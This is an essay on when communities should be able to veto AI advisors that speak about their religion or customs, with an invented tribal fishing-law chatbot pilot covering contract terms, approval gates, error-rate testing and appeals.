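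The best reply is that an advisor often speaks in the tradition's voice instead of describing it. A historian writes that priests claim the power to absolve sins, while Father Justin pronounced absolution. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some Islamic systems present themselves as educational, while others give answers that resemble fatwas (rulings on Islamic law by a qualified scholar). Lincoln's own first question about any religious statement is "Who speaks here?", and for most advisors the answer is a software firm. Tuck and Yang accuse social scientists of acting as a "ventriloquist" for the people they study, and the charge fits a program that says "we believe" even better.

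This reply justifies letting a community veto an advisor's voice, but not its subject. A church could stop a firm from using a priest character or an official-sounding name, but the firm could then release a guide that gives the same information in the third person. Some users would still treat it as an authority. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) warns that people may see spiritual legitimacy in a purely statistical system. But readers make the same mistake about books, and a clear label is a better remedy than a ban.

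### Help that members want

A veto can also keep an advisor from the people it was meant for. According to *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, early studies suggest people bring questions about faith and meaning to AI particularly where religious authorities are "distant, contested, or unavailable". If those authorities hold the veto, they can block the advisor for people they don't reach.

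*Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* acknowledges the same problem in medical research but suggests that community consent could still be a precondition. It describes a stepwise model, which malaria researchers used in Mali, in which every social unit consulted needs a veto. Caution meant to protect a community can harm it even when no leader refuses. *Australia*, an article on the regulation of genomic data, reports that fear of harming Indigenous Australians led researchers to leave them out of much genomic research. The results are therefore less relevant to them, which could widen gaps in health.

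Defenders can answer that a bad advisor doesn't help people, and that a refusal needn't be final. The Expert Mechanism says a people may withhold consent temporarily because the process was flawed, and may propose an alternative. This answer works if the developer can fix the fault and the people denied the advisor can vote out whoever refused it. A tribal government answers to its voters for a poor decision about a language tool, as any elected government would, but a bishop or the director of a patients' charity doesn't, so a refusal by either should need stronger reasons.

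### Leaders who escape criticism

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that rights for cultural groups can disadvantage women. Her *Feminism and Multiculturalism* describes women's equality and the protection of minority cultures as political aims that people seldom see as conflicting. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh restates the concern that a culture's self-proclaimed leaders, almost always men, shouldn't be its only spokesmen. Lincoln sees the same mistake among scholars who take a group's "dominant fraction" for the whole group, for instance by letting texts by Brahmins define Hinduism. A developer would repeat the mistake by giving a council of male elders a veto over an AI advisor's answers about marriage.

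Spinner-Halev's *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* (2001) probably gives the best reply. He agrees that group rights often empower leaders, but distinguishes groups that a state oppresses from groups that it doesn't. Israel may reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage. A mostly Jewish legislature rewriting Muslim family law is different, because imposing reform on people whom the state oppresses is itself an injustice, and often a worse one than the discrimination it would correct.

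Okin suggested including younger women in negotiations over group rights. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that choosing them this way resembles "divide and rule". A foreign software company isn't a state, but it does something similar when it decides which members of an oppressed people to listen to. The Expert Mechanism offers a reasonable compromise, in which women, young people and people with disabilities need representation but the people itself chooses its representatives.

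Spinner-Halev also separates rights that give a group power over its members from rights that don't. A veto over an outside firm's product gives leaders power over members if the product would have told a wife how to get a divorce, even though the veto directly restrains only the firm. Leaders therefore shouldn't be able to block accurate answers about members' legal rights or about the leaders' own conduct. Even Tuck and Yang, who strongly defend refusal, distinguish between people, whom refusal should protect, and power, which "deserves the most careful scrutiny".

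### Hold-outs and delay

A council with a veto can refuse a good advisor to get paid for approving it. How much it can demand depends mostly on when the developer asks. Suppose an advisor costs $90,000 to build and will earn $100,000. If the developer asks before building, the council can get at most $10,000, because the developer won't start if the council demands more. If the developer asks after spending the money, the council can demand almost the full $100,000, since the developer is still better off with a few dollars than with nothing. Several councils with separate vetoes could each try this, and together they could also wrongly refuse more good advisors than a single council would.

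Asking for money isn't extortion if the advisor uses the community's recordings. The payment is then the price of the material, and the Expert Mechanism regards benefit sharing as part of a proper agreement. A demand for money is harder to defend when the community supplied nothing and isn't at risk, because the future users who pay more, or never get the advisor, have done nothing to deserve that.

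Delay harms users even if everyone negotiates honestly. Steel notes that more than 3.5 million people received HIV prevention pills at least once in 2023, so getting such a drug even slightly sooner would have been very valuable. He still accepts that researchers should sometimes wait. He imagines that doctors have found a suspicious lump in a hospital patient who can't make decisions and has no known relatives. It's reasonable to spend some time looking for a relative, but letting the patient die while the search continued wouldn't be respectful, because respect includes caring about someone's health.

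That comparison suggests waiting longer when a decision depends heavily on values and less when delay is dangerous. Steel's example of a decision that hardly depends on values is a study of cooling roof coatings in Burkina Faso, since almost nobody wants a hotter house. A decision about an advisor on religious marriage depends far more on values, and people can usually manage without the advisor for a few months. An advisor that helps speakers of a minority language describe symptoms to a doctor is closer to the roof coatings.

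### Substitution by a general model

When a community blocks a specialized advisor, the people who wanted it may take the same questions to a general model that no community has tested. General models also have faults, such as the uneven advice on religious conversion that Israelsen and colleagues found.

Whether a veto reduces harm depends on what share of their questions users take to a general model instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the advisor gives 30 harmful answers per 1,000 questions and the general model gives 50. If users take 80% of their questions to the general model after a veto, they get 40 harmful answers instead of 30. If they take half, they get 25. The veto reduces harm only if they take less than 60% (30 ÷ 50).

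But users may trust the specialized advisor more. If they act on 40% of its harmful answers and only 20% of the general model's, the advisor leads to 12 harmful actions. The general model leads to 8 even when 80% of the questions move there, so a refusal would reduce harm. A community's approval would probably raise trust further, so a council should be more careful about an advisor that will carry its name. The calculation leaves out the good answers that a refusal would also take away.

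Defenders of a veto can reply that a people doesn't have to accept a false account of itself in its own name, even if a worse one is available elsewhere. That is a fair point about self-determination, so the objection doesn't defeat the case for a power to refuse. But the objection does show that a community uses that power badly if it compares an advisor with a perfect one. Before it decides, a council that cares about its members' safety should put the same questions to the general models they already use.

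### What approval can't excuse

A community's approval shouldn't exempt an advisor from general safety tests. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observes in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that some libertarians think informed consent is enough to justify an action, while most other people think it is necessary but not enough. A community's approval justifies even less than an individual's consent, because the people who approve are often not the people at risk.

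A community can give up only claims that belong to it. It can decide to share a story or tolerate a clumsy translation, but it can't give up a diabetic member's claim not to receive dangerous advice about fasting, or an outsider's claim to be safe from members whom the advisor has stirred up. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a similar limit by requiring indigenous peoples' institutions to respect international human rights standards. The Expert Mechanism applies this limit to consent and asks for particular attention to elders, women, children and people with disabilities.

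Approval can also come from a group that doesn't speak for the whole community. An experiment in fertilizing the ocean off British Columbia went ahead with the consent of one Haida band council. The islands' other Haida council hadn't approved it, and many Haida people rejected it.

The danger is that outsiders could present their own values as safety standards. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and an adult may legally do so in many countries. An advisor that explains this teaching accurately shouldn't fail a safety test, even if the tester finds the teaching terrible. It should fail if it says that refusing blood carries no medical risk, or tells parents to hide a bleeding child from doctors. General tests are easiest to defend when they cover false statements about danger and advice that puts someone at risk without their consent.

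### Three thought experiments

**An accurate advisor that the clergy dislike.** A firm builds a guide to one church's teaching and history. Historians and theologians find no errors in it, but the clergy object because it fully answers questions about abuse. None of the four arguments supports a veto here. A church isn't a people with a right to govern itself, and the guide never claims to speak for the church, so the church's authority over its own voice isn't at stake. The harm is embarrassment to its leaders, the clergy have pointed out no mistakes, and the developer doesn't need their trust.

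The result changes if the advisor accurately describes a tribe's secret ceremonies. Greater accuracy then makes the wrong worse, because the tribe objects to outsiders having the knowledge at all. Self-determination and the exception for knowledge that members may not disclose both support a refusal. A test of accuracy can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

Suppose a language tutor is funny and popular with learners but teaches grammar that elders consider wrong, and the community's government wants to release it. Self-determination gives the community the right to make this choice, even if it is a bad one, and the developer shouldn't overrule it merely because a linguist objects. The argument from knowledge supports the elders, since enjoying a lesson doesn't qualify anyone to judge its grammar. The elders should therefore score the tutor, and learners should see the scores.

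The argument from harm also favors the elders, who can't opt out of changes to their language. But it isn't decisive, because languages change anyway and young speakers have a claim to the language too. If the popular advisor instead recommends herbs in place of insulin, it fails the general safety test despite its popularity, and nobody needs to resolve the dispute between elders and young speakers.

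Catholics who want women to become priests create a chatbot that explains Catholicism as they understand it, and the bishops want to stop it. The bishops can't object that outsiders are speaking for Catholics, because the builders are Catholics speaking for themselves, with members' knowledge of the religion. A veto justified as protecting Catholics from error would let one side of an internal dispute silence the other, and people who mistake the dominant fraction for the whole group wouldn't notice the problem.

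The bishops can still insist that the chatbot not claim their approval, and that it state the Church's official teaching correctly where it disagrees. The answer might differ if the dissidents belonged to an Indigenous people. The Expert Mechanism wants peoples to settle such tensions through their own laws and institutions, so an outside developer shouldn't decide the dispute by supplying one faction with software. Membership also doesn't give dissidents a right to every story. Tuck and Yang write that the stories they carry from their own families and communities "are not always ours to give away".

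## A worked plan for a pilot governed by a community

In this invented example, a tribe has 4,000 members, a salmon river and an elected council that the US government recognizes. An outside software company wants to build a chatbot to answer members' questions about the tribe's fishing law and customs, such as which stretches of river are open this week, who may set a net or how to share the first catch. The council is interested but wants to be able to stop the project at any point. Most of the contract terms come from real tribes.

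Those terms come from research rules because there is little tribal law on AI to copy. The Native Nations Center for Tribal Policy Research's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025) reports that no tribal nation was believed to have adopted a law regulating AI by November of that year. A playbook for tribes is meant to cover AI contracts and pilots, but its phases are still under development, according to Open Sovereignty Lab's *Introduction*.

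### First contact and the contract

The company first talks to an enthusiastic manager in the tribe's fisheries department, but the manager's support isn't permission. *Partnering with Tribal Nations on Research* (2021), guidance from the National Congress of American Indians, warns researchers that they can't start on the approval of program staff alone and must go through the tribe's official process. The company also needs people in the tribe who will oversee the work. Under *Practicing Pikyav* (2024), the policy of the Karuk Tribe on the Klamath River in California, most project leaders must recruit a three-person review committee, and failing to find one may mean that the project isn't a priority for the tribe. The invented council adopts this rule to filter out unwanted projects before the council has spent much time on them.

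Most of the contract draws on four documents. CRIT's *Human and Cultural Research Code* (2020) is a law of the Colorado River Indian Tribes, and Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate's *Research Code* (2024) is a Dakota tribe's revised code. Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians' *Research Agreements* is part of a North Dakota tribe's code. The *Sovereign Data, Sharing, and Security Agreement* of the Yurok Tribe, another Klamath River people, is a template that others may adapt if they credit the tribe.

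| Subject | Existing term | Use in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | CRIT: a council resolution, then a signed agreement, then a permit | The company gets no recordings until it has all three |
| Consent | Yurok Tribe: only in signed writing, and an unused right isn't waived | Silence never means yes |
| Changes | CRIT: changes go through approval again | Major updates need new permission |
| Harm | CRIT: the researcher reports it within 24 hours | The same, for every serious error |
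| Reuse | Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate: no blanket consent to unspecified later studies | The company can't train other products on pilot conversations |
| Sales | Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians: a separate agreement on sales and proceeds | The pilot is free, and selling access needs a second contract |
| Breach | Yurok Tribe: ten days to explain in writing how the breach will be cured, or the other side may end the agreement | The same |
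| Penalties | CRIT: up to $25,000 per violation and a ban on future research | $25,000 for each unapproved release or update |

A large company might willingly pay $25,000 to release on time. The Yurok Tribe's template relies mainly on court orders that make the other party do what the contract requires, and that party accepts the tribal court's jurisdiction. An order to restore the previous version of a chatbot would probably protect members better than a fine.

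One Yurok term requires the outside party to keep project data on machines that it owns and physically holds. Many chatbots would break that rule because they send each question, along with passages from the library, to a model on another firm's servers. The AI company could run a downloadable model on its own machines or ask the council for a signed exception. According to Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025), the Cherokee Nation instead encourages its staff to use a secure, closed-source model. That may be enough for published fishing law, but unpublished recordings of elders need more protection.

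The company pays for the council's review and the judges' time regardless of the outcome, so nobody has to approve the advisor to get paid. The two sides also settle any release fee at the start, because the council could demand a higher one once the company has spent money on the pilot.

### Seven gates

| Gate | What the council receives | What it decides | Time limit | If it doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
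| Purpose | Proposal, funders, risks and expected profits | Whether to continue, and whom the advisor serves | 60 days | The company stops |
| Sources and forbidden topics | A list of every document and recording | What the advisor may use and what it must refuse | 60 days | The item stays out |
| Test | Questions, scoring guide, possible judges and a proposed pass mark | Settles all four jointly with the company | 60 days | No test, so no pilot |
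| Pilot | Scores and every wrong answer | Whether 40 volunteers may use the advisor for eight weeks | 60 days | Nobody gets access |
| Release | Pilot results and complaints | Whether to open it to members, to everyone or to nobody, for one year | 60 days | The advisor stays offline after the pilot |
| Updates | A description of the change and new test results | Whether the new version may replace the old one | 21 days | The old version stays |
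| Renewal or withdrawal | A yearly report, 90 days before permission ends | Another year or a shutdown | 90 days | Permission ends and the advisor goes offline |

The 60 days come from the Yurok Tribe's template, which gives the tribe that long to answer a request to disclose data. A shorter limit might run out before anyone met. TNRG, which handles research proposals for the Turtle Mountain Band, accepts them until the 28th of each month, and the review board meets on the second Wednesday of the following month. A proposal that arrives on the 29th waits about six weeks. Updates can't wait that long, so the council delegates them to the three-person committee.

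If the council uses all its time at the five gates before release, the company waits 300 days in addition to doing the work. That delay hurts members who want the advisor, and a council could also end a project without explanation by never responding. So if the council misses a deadline, the company can put its request first on the agenda of the next public meeting or leave without penalty, but it still can't go ahead. During the pause, the company can still block a dangerous answer immediately, because that only takes something away from the advisor.

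### Sources and forbidden topics

The council approves what the advisor may use and has it refuse broad subjects, such as all ceremonies and the exact location of any family's fishing place. It doesn't give the company a detailed list of secrets, because the list would reveal them. For example, the instruction "Don't discuss the ceremony at the upper pool" would reveal that there is one. The company has the advisor retrieve information from the recordings and doesn't train the model on them, so deleting a recording removes it from the advisor.

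The council's permission isn't always enough. The Karuk Tribe's policy provides for consent from particular families affected by a project, and the invented tribe lets a family keep its own stories out even if the council wants them in. But the council can't forbid everything it finds inconvenient. The advisor must be able to explain the tribe's published law and how to contest a fishing citation.

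### Test questions and the pass mark

The council and the company define a serious error as an answer that could get someone fined or hurt, damage the salmon run, or reveal a forbidden subject. Such errors already happen. Split Reed's *Duck Hunters Cited After AI Gives Them Incorrect Season Dates* describes Idaho hunters who relied on an AI search summary that had apparently used proposed dates instead of the official ones. In another case, the AI gave the fishing rules for a similarly named river in another state. Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* warns of search results that cite failed bills as current law.

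The test uses two lists of questions. For the main list, staff collect questions that members have asked the fisheries office, add some from members who live far away, and draw 300 at random. The advisor answers each one once. The judges write a second list of 50 hard questions, including some about a season the council proposed and then rejected, some about a neighboring river with a similar name, and several that try to get the advisor to discuss forbidden subjects. The advisor answers each of these six times. A single serious error on either list blocks the pilot.

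If the advisor makes a serious error in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So when a test finds no serious errors, the upper limit on the true rate of such errors is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

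| Answers, none with a serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance that an advisor with a 1% rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 74% |
| 300 | about 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | practically zero |

The rule only works if the answers are independent and the questions are representative. Ten questions reworded 30 times don't count as 300 independent questions. The resulting limit also applies only to the mix of questions tested. If 30 of the 300 come from members who live away from the river, the limit for that group is still about 10%. The hard list can't be used for this calculation because the judges picked its questions to be difficult.

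Asking a question once is also a poor way to establish that the advisor answers it safely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that among risky prompts with no unsafe answer in five tries, 16% produced one within 150 tries on one model and 3.8% on another. The first model's overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. One answer per question is therefore enough to estimate an overall rate, but the hard questions need repeats. Because even six safe answers prove little about a single question, the tribe keeps restricted recordings out of the library instead of relying on the advisor to refuse.

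With a pass mark of zero errors, good systems would often fail. An advisor with one serious error per 500 answers would fail the main list about 45% of the time, so the contract allows three attempts a year, each with 300 new questions. Without any improvement between attempts, that advisor would have about a 91% chance of passing at least once, and one with a 1% error rate would have a 14% chance. Allowing three attempts raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.4%, which seems acceptable.

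### Judges' hours and pay

The six judges are two fisheries officers, two elders who fish, a younger member who lives in a city and a fluent speaker of the tribe's language. Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy* reports a similar requirement that fluent speakers must back any AI application involving Cherokee. Council members don't judge, because they decide on the results later. In a small tribe nearly everyone is related, so the judges disclose their interests and the review committee can excuse a conflict in writing, as CRIT's board can.

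One judge scores each of the 600 answers, and a company employee scores them separately. Suppose they disagree on 15%, or 90 answers. A second judge reads those, plus a random tenth of the other 510 in case both scorers missed something. That makes 141 second readings. If the two judges differ on a fifth of them, about 28 answers, three judges discuss those.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
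| Choosing questions and writing model answers | 350 questions, 6 minutes each | 35 |
| Training | 6 judges, 3 hours each | 18 |
| First reading | 600 answers, 4 minutes each | 40 |
| Second reading | 141 answers, 4 minutes each | 9 |
| Discussion | 28 answers, 3 judges, 10 minutes each | 14 |
| **Total** | | **116** |

At $60 an hour, this costs about $7,000. If the scorers disagreed twice as often, the total would rise only to about 130 hours, though so much disagreement would suggest the scoring guide is unclear. Expanding the main list to 3,000 questions would add roughly 560 hours and $33,000. A company could probably afford that, but a tribe of 4,000 might not have enough experts with time to do the work, or enough different questions about fishing to fill the list.

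The rule of three also assumes that the judges notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, finding none in 300 answers puts the limit at 1.25%.

### Pilot and release

The pilot is small because an advisor that has passed can still be wrong fairly often. Forty volunteers who each ask five questions a week for eight weeks will get 1,600 answers. If 1% of answers are seriously wrong, the volunteers will get 16 of them, and 400 volunteers would get 160. Each volunteer consents individually and agrees to check the posted notice before fishing. The company removes names before the judges read any conversations, since a member who asks about fishing in closed water may not want a fisheries officer to know.

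The judges read 400 randomly chosen answers from the pilot, which takes 27 hours and costs $1,600. If they find no serious error, the advisor has given 700 clean answers, counting the 300 from the main list, and the upper limit on its rate of serious errors falls to about 0.4%. The true limit is somewhat higher because the pilot's 40 users tend to repeat questions. The pilot stops immediately if the advisor reveals a forbidden subject or makes two serious errors.

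Before voting on release, the council also sees how a general chatbot that members already use did on the same 300 questions. The council might then open the advisor to members but not to visiting anglers, who have no claim to the tribe's customs and could crowd the river.

### From a complaint to a permanent test

Suppose the council closes the lower river at seven one morning because the water is too warm. At nine, a volunteer asks the advisor whether the lower river is open. The advisor answers yes because it is using yesterday's notice. The company could apologize and fix the answer, but a later update might bring the fault back.

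Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger" to prevent this. The ledger is a record that software can read, and it links what people contributed to what the developer changed. In this case it would work as follows:

1. The company records the volunteer's report, how it may use the report and what it pays her.
2. With a judge, it turns the report into a test, made up of several questions about water that closed the same day and a rule for scoring the answers.
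3. It makes the advisor check the current notice before answering, and links this change to the report.
4. It runs the test on the repaired version and records the result.
5. It reruns the test on every later version. If one fails, a steward chosen by the community can pause answers about open water until the company fixes the fault.

If the test catches a fault in a later version, the volunteer earns a credit, which the contract can convert into money. Mushkani also offers a model clause requiring the supplier to hand over the ledger with each release and major update.

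A clean rerun shows only that old faults haven't returned. It can't show the overall error rate, because the company has already seen those questions and corrected the answers. After a small update, such as new season dates, the company reruns the ledger's tests and the hard list, and judges read any answers that changed. A new underlying model must also pass a test of 300 newly drawn questions.

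Nobody has yet tried the ledger in a long-running public system. Mushkani based it on documents from four urban planning projects, only one of which specified how it paid participants. A company can ignore the ledger unless a contract binds it or the tribe controls the servers. The ledger also creates a privacy problem that is worse in a small tribe, where "a net fisher from the upper village" may identify one person.

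### Refusals, appeals and members who disagree

The council can refuse at any gate for any reason, and nobody can override it. It must give written reasons within 14 days of the vote, though it may say only that restricted knowledge is involved. The company can then ask once for reconsideration, under rules that CRIT and the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate both use. The company has 30 days to show that it has new information, that circumstances have changed or that the reviewers broke their own procedure. The reviewers have another 30 days to reconsider, and their second decision is final.

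The appeal sections of both codes cover only researchers, so a member who thinks the council approved something too easily can't use them. Either tribe can hold a public hearing on a controversial proposal, but the invented tribe goes further and lets any 30 adult members demand a hearing within 30 days. If they object to an approval, the release waits until after the hearing. If they object to a refusal, the council must vote again in public, but the advisor stays offline in the meantime. This favors caution because the council can approve an advisor later but can't take back a story once strangers have read it.

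Any member with a safety complaint can report a serious error directly to the steward without collecting signatures. The steward can then pause the affected answers for a week without asking the council.

The council can also withdraw permission altogether. Development Gateway's *Deep Dive on Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) describes free, prior and informed consent as revocable at any stage, and the Yurok Tribe's template lets the council end the agreement whenever it decides that doing so is best for the tribe. The company then has 24 hours to switch off the advisor, after which it returns the recordings and deletes its copies. The company may also leave, but it must give 60 days' notice so that members can go back to calling the fisheries office.

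### Changing one fact at a time

If the US government doesn't recognize the tribe but its members accept their leaders, most of the plan still works. The leaders can form an association and sign the contract under state law. They wouldn't have the tribal court or its penalties, and the advisor may have to treat state fishing law as binding on members. If there are no leaders whom members accept, nobody can hold the veto. The company can still pay judges, run the test and ask individual families for their recordings, but it can't claim that the community approved.

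If the community has two rival councils, a signature from one could turn out to be worthless, so the approval gates fail first. Part of the test fails too, because the judges have no agreed answer to score against if one council opens the lower river and the other closes it. The company should wait if it can. If both councils want the advisor anyway, the contract could require both to agree before the advisor starts and let either one shut it down. The advisor would then report any conflict over a closure and tell members to stay off the disputed stretch. But each council could use its veto to put pressure on the other.

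The plan still works if the company only uses a general model whose weights are already public. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Running it locally also makes the tribe's data easier to protect. But if somebody has already trained a model on the tribe's recordings and published it, the council can't stop the release, control updates or withdraw the copies. Open Sovereignty Lab's *Digital Colonization and Consent* lists as unsettled the question of what tribes should do about models trained on their data without consent.

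The council would still control its name and its current fishing notices. It could refuse to endorse the public model, test it with its own questions and warn members about the errors. Next season's dates won't be in the copied weights, so an official advisor with current notices would soon be more useful than the copies. But people who kept using a copy could be fined for following last year's rules.
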